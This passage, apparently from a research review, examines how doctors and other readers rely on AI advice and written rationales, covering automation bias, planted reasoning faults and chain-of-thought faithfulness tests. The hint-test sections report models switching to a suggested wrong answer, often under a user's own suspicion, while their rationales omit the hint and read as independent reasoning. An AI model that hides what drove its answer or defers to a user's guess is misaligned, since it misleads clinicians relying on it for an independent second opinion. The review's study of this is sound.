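The most experienced physicians remained the most accurate, but their accuracy fell by more points than any other group's. Hedman and colleagues conclude that the AI misled less experienced participants more often, but this is true only if each group's loss is measured relative to the accuracy it had to lose. If the physicians in the skin experiment had also lost 36% of their accuracy, their score would have fallen by about four points, from 11.5% to 7.4%. With so few correct answers, that drop would have been hard to distinguish from no change.

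The eardrum figures are rough because they come from three images and the most experienced group had only 34 members. Participants also changed some answers for no apparent reason. When a participant and the AI were both right, the participant still switched to a wrong answer 9% of the time.

The mammogram experiment by Dratsch and colleagues gives a fairer comparison of experience levels, because without wrong suggestions all three groups of radiologists rated about 80% of images correctly. Wrong suggestions cut the accuracy of even the most experienced group by almost half. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that accuracy fell to 24.8% among moderately experienced radiologists, only five points better than among the least experienced. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, wrong feedback lowered accuracy by 9.6% among radiography students and by 4.3% among qualified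 radiographers. Experience therefore usually reduces the harm from wrong predictions but doesn't remove it.

### Dermatologists who kept their own mistakes

Specialists can also lose accuracy by ignoring an AI that is right. Küper and colleagues studied 223 dermatologists with an average of 15.5 years' experience. For each of 24 images of skin lesions, the dermatologists gave a rating from 0 (definitely benign) to 100 (definitely malignant), saw a simulated AI's rating with no explanation, and could then revise their own. The researchers told them that the AI was 80% accurate, and it was right about 19 of the 24 images.

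| Dermatologist's final answer | First answer wrong, AI right | First answer right, AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 139 (10.0%) | 487 (85.6%) |
| Wrong | 1,245 (90.0%) | 82 (14.4%) |

Underreliance was a far larger problem than overreliance. Dermatologists kept a wrong answer despite correct advice 1,245 times, and abandoned a correct answer after wrong advice 82 times. Their accuracy rose by about one percentage point, to 65%. Following the AI on every image would have raised it to 79%.

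Dermatologists did not seem to be good at recognising the AI's mistakes, even though they kept a right answer after wrong advice 85.6% of the time. They gave up a right answer after wrong advice in the other 14.4% of cases, and corrected a wrong answer after right advice only 10.0% of the time. If they had recognised the mistakes well, they should have given up right answers much less often than they corrected wrong ones. The scoring may account for part of this. Ratings from 41 to 60 counted as wrong, so a dermatologist who became a little less sure of a right answer could lose credit for it. When measured by how far they moved their rating toward the AI's, dermatologists gave slightly more weight to right advice, but they moved only about a tenth of the way on average.

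Dermatologists with more years of experience trusted the AI slightly less and followed it slightly less, whether it was right or wrong. They were no more accurate at this task than less experienced dermatologists, either before or after seeing the AI's advice.

Specialists in other fields also dismiss good advice. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) cites work by Jussupow and colleagues in which experienced radiologists were more likely to ignore correct advice, especially when it contradicted their first diagnosis. *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence* studied doctors examining Barrett's oesophagus, a change in the lining of the gullet that can lead to cancer. Non-experts were more likely than experts to change a wrong decision after correct AI advice. Outside medicine, experienced tutors in *AI Knows Best?* (2025) sometimes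 passed over correct suggestions, while novices were more inclined to trust the AI.

### What a prior diagnosis can and can't do

In Khanna and colleagues' mathematical model, advice multiplies a reader's odds, which helps explain how a strong initial opinion can both protect experts and hold them back. Suppose an emergency doctor thinks an aneurysm is 20 times as likely as a kidney stone. The LLM answers "kidney stone", and she treats this as raising the odds of a stone tenfold. She still thinks an aneurysm is twice as likely, so she orders a scan. Her patient, who began with no opinion either way and gives the answer the same weight, now thinks a stone is ten times as likely.

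Suppose instead that the doctor starts with the wrong view, that a stone is 20 times as likely as an aneurysm, and the LLM correctly answers "aneurysm". By the same arithmetic, she still thinks a stone is twice as likely. That leaves a one-in-three chance of an aneurysm, which should be enough to make her order the scan anyway, but she would be wrong in a task that asks only for the most likely diagnosis. A doctor with a firm opinion is equally hard to sway with right or wrong advice, so firmness helps only if firm opinions are usually right. This was true of the dermatologists to some extent, since those who were more confident in their first ratings were also more accurate.

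A prior diagnosis gives a doctor little protection if she is unsure of it. If she thinks an aneurysm is only twice as likely as a stone, the same wrong advice leaves her thinking a stone is five times as likely as an aneurysm. This may be why, in Khanna and colleagues' experiment, wrong advice with a rationale seemed to hurt accurate but unsure students the most. A prior diagnosis also can't help if it contains the same mistake as the AI's answer, or if the doctor reads that answer before forming her own view.

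Expertise could also protect a doctor by letting her judge the AI's reasons. If she sees that the argument for a stone leaves out her patient's blood pressure, she can give it less weight, even if she was unsure at the start. Unlike a firm opinion, judging the reasons would let her reject bad advice and still accept good advice. The dermatologists who saw only a number had no reasons to judge. Küper and colleagues suggest that explanations might prompt experienced doctors to reconsider.

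### Specialists with sources to check

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) tested 46 dermatology physicians, 43 of whom had finished their specialist training. Each answered 16 multiple-choice questions alone, then saw an answer from an LLM, Llama 4 Scout, with citations to guidelines, textbooks and case reports. They judged whether each source supported the LLM's answer and could revise their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

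These physicians switched to right advice in 64.3% of eligible cases, compared with 10.0% in the experiment by Küper and colleagues. But they kept a right answer when the advice was wrong only 64.6% of the time, compared with 85.6% in that experiment. The tasks were very different, so the comparison is loose, but it would fit the idea that reasons and sources make specialists more likely to follow advice, whether it is right or wrong.

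The physicians' opinion of the sources was closely related to what they did.

| | At least one source seemed to support the AI's answer | No source seemed to support it |
|---|---|---|
| Switched from a wrong answer to right advice | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
| Kept a right answer despite wrong advice | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

Specialists almost always rejected a wrong answer when no source seemed to support it. When a source did seem to support it, they gave up their own right answer in 15 of 23 cases. Apparent support was generally a useful guide. On questions that three physicians had rated, the AI was right 92.9% of the time when at least two of them found a supporting source, and 65.8% of the time otherwise. But relying on apparent support led specialists to replace right answers with wrong ones when the supported answer was wrong.

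The experiment doesn't prove that the citations caused this. Chanda and colleagues asked physicians to judge the sources independently of whether they thought the answer was right, but physicians already persuaded by the answer might still have judged its sources more favorably. No group saw the AI's answers without citations, and the counts for wrong advice are small. Even so, when these specialists had worked out the right answer and the AI disagreed, they ended up wrong in a third of cases, despite having the cited evidence in front of them.

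## Whether readers notice faults in step-by-step reasoning

A rationale can expose a wrong answer only if the reader notices the faulty step. In Spitzer and colleagues' experiment, the correctness of GPT-4's explanations had little influence on the radiologists, but that doesn't show whether they noticed the mistakes. Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) asked readers directly whether they noticed mistakes in *Critical or Compliant?*, though the reasoning concerned moral rather than medical judgements.

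### Planted faults in moral reasoning

Park and colleagues recruited 800 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. Each person saw one picture with a short description of a social situation, a step-by-step rationale and a verdict on whether the behaviour was morally wrong. Half of the verdicts matched the label in a published set of moral scenarios, and half contradicted it.

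GPT-4V wrote the rationales, and the researchers checked that they were free of faults. They then introduced one fault into each of some rationales and left the rest unchanged. An omission removes a premise or step that the verdict depends on. A contradiction makes one step conflict with another. An invention, which the paper calls a hallucination, adds a detail that is in neither the picture nor the description. Participants said whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error, then rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed with the verdict and how much they trusted the system.

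| Reasoning | Readers who reported an error | Agreement | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 15.5% | 4.21 | 3.23 |
| Omission | 39.4% | 4.00 | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 3.52 | 2.33 |
| Invention | 66.3% | 3.38 | 2.22 |

Readers did not have to say where the error was, so some of those who reported one may not have found the planted fault. Suppose that readers who missed it raised false alarms as often as readers of clean rationales did. The share who really noticed the fault, *d*, then follows from

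*share reporting an error = d + (1 − d) × 0.155*

This gives about 63% for contradictions, 60% for inventions and only 28% for omissions.

A wrong verdict made readers more likely to report faults in rationales that had none. They reported an error in 4% of these rationales when the verdict was right and 27% when it was wrong. They reported an omission in 31% and 48%, respectively. Park and colleagues suggest that some participants took their disagreement with the verdict as evidence of an error in the reasoning. That is reasonable, but the case for rationales depends on readers using the reasoning to judge the verdict.

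The planted faults also did little to lower readers' agreement with wrong verdicts. Average agreement with a wrong verdict was 2.54 when the reasoning had no planted fault, 2.81 with an omission, 2.45 with a contradiction and 2.07 with an invention. Agreement with a right verdict fell much further, from 5.86 without a fault to 5.15, 4.62 and 4.68 with the same three faults. However, ratings of wrong verdicts had less room to fall.

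Readers who missed a fault rated the AI almost as highly as readers of clean rationales did, with an average of 4.08 for agreement and 3.12 for trust. Those who reported an error gave 3.30 and 1.99. The direction of cause is unclear, since people who disliked a verdict may have been readier to report an error. Of the readers who saw an omission, 27.5% both missed it and gave a rating of at least 5 for agreement or trust, about twice the share for either other fault. (An appendix to the paper gives higher figures for omissions, 35% and 42%, without explaining the difference.)

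### Confident wording

Park and colleagues also varied the tone, using words such as "may" and "perhaps" in hedged versions and phrases such as "definitely" and "it is evident that" in confident ones.

| Tone | Readers who reported an error | Agreement | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedged | 50.4% | 3.70 | 2.56 |
| Neutral | 47.0% | 3.85 | 2.70 |
| Confident | 40.5% | 3.78 | 2.70 |

Confident wording made readers less likely to report an error but left agreement and trust almost unchanged. The reporting rates seem to include rationales without errors, because they average about 46%, whereas readers reported errors in about 58% of the flawed rationales. Part of the drop may therefore reflect fewer false alarms rather than more missed errors. However, Park and colleagues report that the drop was largest for omissions.

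### Why omissions are hard to see

An invented case shows why faults in a rationale can be hard to notice. A woman of 34 has sudden chest pain, and an LLM diagnoses viral pleurisy, an inflammation of the lining around the lungs. Its rationale has four steps: she had a cold last week, and pleurisy often follows a viral infection; her pain is sharp and worse when she breathes in, which is typical of pleurisy; her chest X-ray is normal, as it often is in pleurisy; therefore pleurisy is the most likely cause. Everything the rationale reports about her is true, but it omits that her left calf is swollen and tender, which suggests a blood clot in the leg. Part of such a clot can break off and lodge in the lung, where it can cause the same pain and leave the X-ray normal.

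Suppose the three findings in the rationale make pleurisy five times as likely as a clot. If a swollen calf is 15 times as common in patients with a clot as in patients with pleurisy, adding that finding makes a clot three times as likely as pleurisy. Omitting it therefore reverses the conclusion, even if every statement in the rationale is true.

If the rationale had contradicted itself, by saying later that breathing did not affect the pain, a careful reader could have noticed from the text alone. If it had invented a finding, such as normal legs, the doctor could have caught the mistake by looking at the patient. But when the calf is simply missing, she can check all three findings against the notes and find each one correct, which will probably reassure her. To discover the omission, she has to consider every finding that the rationale does not mention and ask whether it would change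 the conclusion. If the notes contain 30 findings, that leaves 27 more to consider, which is close to making the diagnosis herself. (A two-sided explanation at least has a natural place for the calf, among the arguments against pleurisy.)

Readers may also supply a missing step themselves. Park and colleagues suggest that some participants assumed the step was too obvious to mention, so they never asked whether it was justified.

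### How common omissions are

Park and colleagues also examined unedited reasoning from six AI models on 200 moral scenarios, and omissions were the most common fault in all six. They report omissions in 56–68% of the rationales. But in a smaller check, they found faults of any kind in only 23% of GPT-5.2's rationales, so 56–68% is probably the share of faults that were omissions, not the share of rationales that contained one.

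Omissions are common in medical output too, although most of the evidence concerns missing facts or actions rather than missing steps in an argument. Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *First, do NOHARM*, found that omitted actions made up more than 80% of the potentially severe errors in AI systems' recommendations. *Should I and Can I Use AI for Forensic Psychiatry Report Writing?* cites a study by Grolleau and colleagues in which Gemini 2.5 Pro left something out of 25 of 100 clinical summaries and invented something in two. Physicians in *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* reported missing information more often than invented information.

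In *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* (2026), reviewers found errors in diagnostic reasoning in 8.8% of 1,008 evaluations, ranging from 1.7% for the best models to 26.7% for the worst. The most common errors were ending the search for information too early, settling on a diagnosis too soon and sticking to a first impression. Invented facts were rare. The typical fault in a medical rationale may therefore be closer to an omission than to a false statement.

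A second AI does not reliably catch these faults. When Park and colleagues asked six models the same general question about errors, they caught 30–68% of omissions, compared with 70–94% of contradictions and 50–88% of inventions. Detection of omissions depended heavily on the wording of the question. In a separate test, an AI judge caught 31% of omissions when asked only about errors in general and 79% when given definitions of the three faults, with a false alarm rate of 20% both times. Asking specifically about missing premises raised detection to 90%, but also raised false alarms to 50%.

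*Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026) found that AI judges of clinical work were also worse at catching missing steps than wrong doses, units or patient identifiers. Misreported clinical values were especially hard to catch, so false statements in medical texts aren't always easy to spot.

### From crowd workers to clinicians

These detection rates may not hold for doctors. The participants were not experts, had no patient to examine and lost nothing if they missed a fault. A doctor who had felt the swollen calf would have a much better chance of noticing that the reasoning left it out. Clinical training also seems to help people judge AI answers. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) asked five physicians and ten lay people to rate replies to patients' questions from ChatGPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The physicians' ratings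 differed clearly between the models, while the lay people rated all three about equally well.

In other ways, the participants had an easier task than doctors do. They judged one case each and were first asked whether the reasoning contained an error, which nobody routinely asks a doctor. Most of them probably also had their own opinion about the moral question, whereas a doctor may consult an LLM because she has no firm view. The ranking of the faults probably applies to doctors better than the percentages do, because any reader has less to notice when something is left out.

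Doctors do miss planted errors in AI text. PCMedProject's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* describes a study in which Biro and colleagues gave 20 primary care physicians 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies, four of which contained errors. The errors were factual mistakes or potentially harmful omissions. For each error, 13 to 15 of the 20 physicians failed to make an adequate correction, and 35–45% of the faulty drafts were sent unedited, according to epocrates' *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (2025). The physicians were reviewing replies to patients, not arguments for a diagnosis, but they were practising doctors and the task resembled their ordinary work.

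### Correct, sound and faithful

A rationale may seem plausible to a doctor who checks it thoroughly and still not be faithful, because something other than the stated reasoning may have produced the answer. Whether the answer is correct and whether the reasoning is sound are two further, separate questions. Reasoning is sound if its steps are true, support the conclusion and leave out nothing important. These invented examples use the woman with the swollen calf, who does have a clot in her lung.

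| What happened | Answer correct? | Reasoning sound? | Report faithful? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The LLM answers "clot" only because the doctor's question suggested it, but cites the pain and the calf | Yes | Yes | No |
| The LLM answers "clot" because it treats all sudden chest pain as a clot, and its rationale says so | Yes | No | Yes |
| The LLM answers "pleurisy" because it gave the calf no weight, and lists only the findings it used | No | No | Yes |
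| A second patient has the same findings but turns out to have pleurisy and a calf injury. The LLM answers "clot" because of the pain and the calf, and cites both | No | Yes | Yes |

The doctor can check whether a rationale is sound by comparing it with the patient, and a scan may later show whether the answer was correct. But she can't tell from reading a rationale whether it is faithful, because the first one in the table would look the same if the pain and the calf findings really had produced the answer.

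### The hint test

Researchers can test faithfulness by planting an influence on the answer and seeing whether the rationale mentions it.

1. They ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. They ask again with a hint that points to a different option, such as a remark that a professor favours it.
3. They keep only the cases in which the model switches to the hinted option, since the hint evidently influenced those answers.
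4. They check whether the rationale mentions the hint.

The faithfulness rate is the number of rationales that mention the hint divided by the number of answers that the hint changed.

Turpin and colleagues showed in 2023 that suggested answers and similar cues changed LLMs' answers without appearing in their step-by-step rationales. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) credits them with the method of adding a cue to a prompt and checking whether the rationale mentions it. Chen and colleagues applied this method to reasoning models in 2025. When a hint changed the model's answer, the rationale mentioned the hint 25% of the time for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% of the time for DeepSeek-R1.

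Young tested 12 newer or comparable models whose weights anyone can download, using 498 questions from general-knowledge and science exams. The rates at which the models mentioned the hints ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, almost twice its score in the earlier study. Young attributes the increase to more explicit hints, a looser definition of a mention and possible updates to the model. Two automated methods scored the same responses and produced overall rates of 69.7% and 82.6%. The test is therefore better at showing that unreported influences exist than at measuring how common they are.

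A doctor who sees only a model's final answer would miss most of its references to the hint. In a rough keyword search, Young found such references in about 87.5% of reasoning traces but only 28.6% of final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero.

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that a rationale may omit the hint because it is incomplete, not because it is unfaithful, since no short text can include everything that influenced a model. When they sampled many responses to the same question from one small model, the chance that at least one mentioned a professor's hint rose to nearly 90%. Extra samples made little difference for hints hidden in formatting or data tags. The objection is a good reason not to call every rationale that omits a hint unfaithful. It helps the doctor less, because she doesn't learn about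 the hint from an incomplete rationale either.

### Deleting the stated reasons

A different test removes something the rationale cites and checks whether the answer changes. In *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models*, Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo (2026) call faithfulness the weakest area of clinical evaluation and find only one medical study of this kind, by Afolabi and colleagues. In that study of 100 medical exam questions, hiding the text supporting a single step changed the answer only about 10% of the time.

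Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, report a similar test of six models on 150 questions. For one question, GPT-4o-mini diagnosed a genetic syndrome in a newborn and listed five reasons. Deleting the heart defect changed its answer, but deleting the baby's facial features or the mother's substance use did not. Across all the questions, 23.3% of the cited concepts changed the answer when deleted.

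These low figures are weaker evidence of unfaithfulness than they appear. A doctor with four good reasons to diagnose appendicitis would keep her diagnosis if she lost one of them, and that would not make her explanation false. Bolla and colleagues also found that deleting a concept changed the answer more often when the original answer was wrong (39.8% of concepts) than when it was right (21.2%), and more often when the model gave inconsistent answers to repeated questions. Almost any edit is likely to change an unstable answer, so the score partly measures instability.

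Removing reasoning steps made all three models slightly less accurate overall, so it harmed more answers than it improved. Afolabi and colleagues say the opposite because they compare the share of wrong answers that became right with the share of right answers that became wrong. ChatGPT-5 had only eight wrong answers to begin with, so correcting even one would raise the first share by 12.5 percentage points.

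### When the doctor supplies the hint

The hint test gave clearer results on the same medical questions. Afolabi and colleagues added a line stating that a particular wrong option was correct. ChatGPT-5 chose that option 74% of the time, Claude Opus 4.1 80% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 85%. Without hints, all three had answered at least 86% of the questions correctly. Claude's explanations mentioned the hint about half the time, while those from the other two models almost never did.

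Doctors give hints of this kind whenever they include their own suspicion in a question. If the doctor asks whether her patient's chest pain could be pleurisy, the LLM may answer pleurisy because she suggested it, then cite the cold and the normal X-ray as its reasons. She would read this as an independent second opinion based on the evidence.

The difference to her could be large. Suppose her suspicions are right 70% of the time. An LLM that always agrees with a right suggestion and agrees with a wrong one 80% of the time tells her very little, and its agreement raises the chance that she is right only to

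*0.70 ÷ (0.70 + 0.30 × 0.80) ≈ 74%*

If she had kept her suspicion to herself, and the LLM picked the right answer from five options 90% of the time and spread its errors evenly over the other four, its agreement would raise the chance that she was right to about 99%. Real questions are less leading than a flat statement that an option is correct, and doctors and LLMs often make the same mistakes, so the true gap between the two cases is probably smaller. But the rationale could be identical in both, so she couldn't tell from it whether her suspicion had influenced the LLM's answer.

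## Experiments outside medicine

Few clinical experiments compare the same AI answer with and without written reasons. This comparison is easier to make with everyday tasks, because researchers can recruit hundreds of people online and choose problems with known answers. But mistakes in these experiments harm nobody, and the participants rarely have a doctor's training.

### Reviews and law-school questions

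*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2021) was an early large comparison, with 1,626 participants. In two of the three tasks, people decided whether a beer or book review was mostly positive or negative. In the third, they answered questions from the LSAT, the law-school admission test. The AI was RoBERTa, a language model much weaker than today's LLMs, and the researchers chose problems on which it was about as accurate as an unaided person.

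The control group saw the AI's answer with a confidence score, so the experiment measured the effect of adding an explanation. For the reviews, the explanation highlighted words that influenced the AI's answer. No software of the time could write a reasonable explanation of an LSAT answer, so one of the researchers wrote them, shortening a textbook's explanations of the right answers to at most two sentences and writing equally concise arguments for the wrong ones. These texts resemble medical rationales more closely than highlighted words do, but the LSAT results show how people respond to arguments written by a person, not an AI.

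Explanations did not significantly change overall accuracy on any task. With beer reviews, for example, people were right 89% of the time with the score alone and 88% with an explanation of the AI's answer. On beer reviews and LSAT questions, however, people who saw an explanation agreed with the AI more, which made them more accurate when it was right and less accurate when it was wrong.

The exception was book reviews, where explanations raised accuracy by five points when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that the AI's mistakes on these reviews were obvious to most people. Participants learned after each review whether they had been right, so a few obvious mistakes may have taught them to ignore the AI.

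*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* later reused the human-written LSAT explanations. ChatGPT-5's own explanations greatly improved recovery from wrong answers, but the human-written ones raised it only from 27.5% to 36.2%, about the same as showing the AI's probabilities for each option (35.0%). So compared with a baseline like the one used in 2021, the human-written explanations made little difference. The ChatGPT-5 result comes from 20 students per group and only four wrong answers. The paper also gives identical test statistics for recovery and overall accuracy, so one of them is probably a copying error.

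The same paper found no such benefit with visual puzzles, in which students chose the missing panel in a grid of shapes. In one study, 27 students answered alone, then saw an AI's answer, then saw either a written explanation from Claude 3.7 Sonnet or a heat map from an image model. Seeing the answer raised their accuracy from 37.0% to 49.8%. The explanation left it at 48.8% but made them more confident. In a second study, students with written explanations recovered from only 16.2% of wrong answers, the lowest rate of any format, though the differences between formats were not significant.

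### Tutors judging praise

*AI Knows Best?* separated the effect of an answer from the effect of its reasons more fully than most clinical experiments have. In the study, 47 trained tutors and 48 people recruited online read what a tutor had said to a student who had just solved a maths problem, and judged whether it was effective praise. Effective praise, unlike "good job", credits the student's effort on something specific. Two senior tutors and a learning scientist set the correct answers.

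Each participant worked through 20 items in each of five conditions: no AI, GPT-4's verdict alone, the verdict with highlighted phrases, the verdict with written reasoning, and the verdict with both. GPT-4 was wrong on four of every 20 items. The table shows how often participants were wrong. Each item had only two possible answers, so participants who were wrong when GPT-4 was wrong had given the same answer as GPT-4.

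| | Tutors, GPT-4 wrong | Online participants, GPT-4 wrong | Tutors, GPT-4 right | Online participants, GPT-4 right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 51.6% | 53.6% | 25.1% | 22.3% |
| Verdict only | 66.0% | 75.5% | 20.6% | 13.4% |
| Verdict and highlighting | 65.4% | 79.2% | 20.2% | 9.9% |
| Verdict and reasoning | 75.0% | 79.7% | 15.6% | 11.5% |
| All three | 71.8% | 83.9% | 16.0% | 8.3% |

Written reasoning significantly increased overreliance, by about six points on average across both groups, and reduced underreliance by about three. Highlighting had no significant effect on either. Neither kind of explanation significantly changed overall accuracy. If these effects held at other levels of AI accuracy, written reasoning would lower people's accuracy whenever the AI was right less than about two-thirds of the time.

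These figures also allow agreement with a wrong answer to be split into shared error, the effect of the answer and the effect of the rationale. Among tutors, shared error accounts for 51.6 points of the 75.0% error rate, the answer alone for 14.4 and the rationale for 9.0. Among online participants, the three parts are 53.6, 21.9 and 4.2 points. As in Khanna and colleagues' prescribing experiment, the rationale added to the harm, but less than the answer did.

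Tutors accepted wrong verdicts from GPT-4 less often than online participants did, though the difference was not significant when they saw written reasoning without highlighting. But tutors also rejected more right verdicts. With the verdict alone, tutors agreed with GPT-4 13 percentage points more often when it was right than when it was wrong, and online participants 11 points more often. The two groups were therefore about equally good at telling right verdicts from wrong ones, but tutors followed GPT-4 less. Because GPT-4 was usually right, this lowered their accuracy. Across all conditions, tutors averaged 71.2% and online participants 74.7%. Both groups would have reached 80% by accepting every verdict.

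The experiment is a weak test of expertise. The tutors were 22 years old on average and, without AI, did no better than the online participants, perhaps because everyone first took a short lesson on effective praise. The correct answers were also partly a matter of opinion. People working alone were wrong on more than half of the items that GPT-4 got wrong, so many of those items were probably borderline.

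### Used-car prices

A larger experiment with a newer model gave a similar result. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* had 240 people judge whether the asking price of a used car was reasonable, with advice from GPT-5.1 that was right 75% of the time. Among people who otherwise saw only the model's overall verdict, adding a short written explanation raised acceptance of right advice from about 68% to 72%, and of wrong advice from about 56% to 60%. Across all the groups, the increase was statistically significant only for right advice.

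Some participants also saw GPT-5.1's conclusions from the photographs alone and from the technical details alone. When the two conclusions matched, people became more willing to accept the overall verdict, although the researchers had chosen the cars so that matching conclusions were no more likely to be right. A doctor could make the same mistake if she treated several steps in a rationale that all point to a kidney stone as separate confirmations.

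### Aircraft identification and knowledge of AI

The largest experiment on automation bias outside medicine tested advice without reasons, so it doesn't measure the effect of rationales. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to decide whether a partly hidden aircraft in a picture belonged to their own military or an enemy's. Participants had seven or ten seconds to look at the picture, then received a recommendation from a supposed AI or human analyst and could change their answer.

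Horowitz and Kahn expected people with a little knowledge of AI to rely on it most, because they would know enough to be impressed but not enough to see its limits. They scored each person's knowledge, familiarity and experience. The estimated chance of switching after AI advice was 20% among people with the lowest scores, peaked at 25% in the middle and fell to 16% among those with the highest.

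However, the curve counts every switch, whether the advice was right or wrong, so it measures willingness to change one's mind more than automation bias. The advice was right only about half the time, no better than guessing between two answers, so people who ignored it lost nothing. Participants averaged 2.65 correct answers in five practice rounds, where guessing would give 2.5, so most also had little skill of their own to rely on.

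Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. On the easier rounds, the cadets switched to wrong AI advice in 3.9% of all trials, including those where the advice was right, and the comparison group did so in 9.0%. When the advice was wrong, the adjusted rates were 8.3% and 18.2%.

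Kahn and colleagues think that military training and lessons about AI may explain the difference, but their comparison can't establish this. The cadets got 77% correct in practice, against 52% for the public, and they took the survey in 2025, three years after the public did. The analysis adjusted for practice scores and for knowledge, familiarity and experience of AI, but not for nationality, although the public sample came from nine countries.

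AI experience may also matter when people see explanations. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), people with AI experience switched to wrong suggestions 32.3% of the time, compared with 40.2% for people without it. Inexperienced people who read text explanations switched to wrong suggestions 73.3% of the time. Experienced people also switched to right suggestions slightly less often (47.1% against 51.0%), so part of their advantage, like the tutors', came from following the AI less.

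### Law, credit and aviation

No 2025 or 2026 experiment has turned up that gave lawyers, lenders, intelligence analysts or pilots the same AI advice with and without a written rationale. *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025) comes closest. Its participants decided on loan applications. Some saw only an AI's prediction and confidence, while others also saw an explanation. But the explanations consisted of similar applicants, the weight of each fact, a rule, or changes that would have altered the prediction, rather than written arguments.

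*Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control* (2026) describes sessions in which air traffic controllers commented aloud while AI agents managed simulated traffic. A display showed which aircraft each agent treated as relevant. Controllers noticed that one agent was guarding against a faster aircraft catching up with a slower one, though the difference in speed was only 12 knots, "which is basically nothing". These experts used the system's reasons to find a fault in its judgement, but the sessions had no comparison group without the display, so the controllers might have noticed the excessive caution anyway.

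### Evidence, time and the cost of error

Differences in access to evidence best explain why rationales helped in some experiments and not in others. LSAT readers can check an argument against the question itself, whereas the price of a used car depends on a market that the advertisement doesn't show. Having the evidence on the screen isn't enough if it is hard to check the rationale against it. The visual puzzles showed everything needed to solve them, but students had to translate the written reasons back into shapes, much as people in Vasconcelos and colleagues' experiment had to trace written directions through a maze. Radiologists looking at a scan may be closer to the LSAT readers, and they did not follow more wrong diagnoses when they saw step-by-step rationales.

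A rationale can also draw attention away from the evidence. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026), eye tracking showed that people given explanations looked less at the shift plan they were meant to judge. They accepted about as many suggestions as before, and the paper concludes that the explanations replaced independent checking. Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) similarly argue in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* that an explanation may make an answer feel complete without making it easier to evaluate.

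Time probably matters too, but none of these experiments varied both the time available and whether a rationale was shown. The tutors and online participants spent about 10 to 12 seconds on an item with written reasoning, around five seconds more than with the verdict alone. That is enough time to read a short argument but hardly enough to test it. In the 2021 experiment, participants spent about a minute on each LSAT question, yet only 2% of those whose comments the researchers analysed said they had used the explanations to check the AI, so extra time does not ensure that people check.

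The consequences of error are the hardest of the three to assess. Bansal and colleagues paid participants a bonus for each right answer, but explanations still led people to follow wrong ones. A doctor has far more reason to be careful than someone earning 30 cents for an LSAT question, so these experiments may overstate how easily doctors would be misled. But lawyers also have strong reasons to be careful, and Blanchard and colleagues note that courts in several jurisdictions have punished lawyers for filing documents containing legal citations invented by AI, which anyone could have looked up.

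## Which kinds of rationale help readers reject wrong answers

Some forms of rationale may be safer than others. A lawyer, for example, can check a legal citation by looking it up, but has no equally quick way to check a fluent argument. A form is worth adopting if readers accept fewer wrong answers with it (*w* falls) and no fewer right ones (*r* does not fall).

### Traces, summaries and two-sided explanations

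Palod and colleagues compared five displays in one experiment, with a separate group of 25 people for each. The participants were high-school graduates, who knew enough science to follow an explanation but mostly couldn't solve the problems themselves. Each person judged eight of DeepSeek R1's answers, four right and four wrong, and earned 25 cents for each correct judgement.

| Display | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Gap (points) |
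|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 |
| Full reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 |
| Trace summary | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 |
| One-sided post-hoc explanation | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 |
| Two-sided explanation | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 |

In Palod and colleagues' study, people who read the full trace accepted right answers 14.6 percentage points more often than the answer-only group, and wrong answers almost exactly as often. They told right answers from wrong about as well as the two-sided group did. These figures don't support the paper's conclusion that traces, like one-sided explanations, are "persuasive but not informative" because people accept more answers with them whether or not the answers are right. The conclusion fits one-sided explanations better, since people who read them also accepted more wrong answers, but that increase of 3.8 points could easily be due to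 chance.

In the paper's figures, people accepted more right answers and rejected more wrong ones with either the two-sided explanation or the trace summary than with the answer alone. The improvements were smaller with the trace summary, but they contradict the paper's claim that only the two-sided explanation improved both.

The two-sided group did accept the fewest wrong answers, 7.3 points fewer than the answer-only group. The percentages imply 96 judgements of wrong answers in each of these groups, with 45 acceptances in one and 52 in the other, so the whole advantage comes from seven judgements. Its standard error, which measures how much such a difference typically varies by chance, is

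*√(0.469 × 0.531 ÷ 96 + 0.542 × 0.458 ÷ 96) ≈ 0.072*

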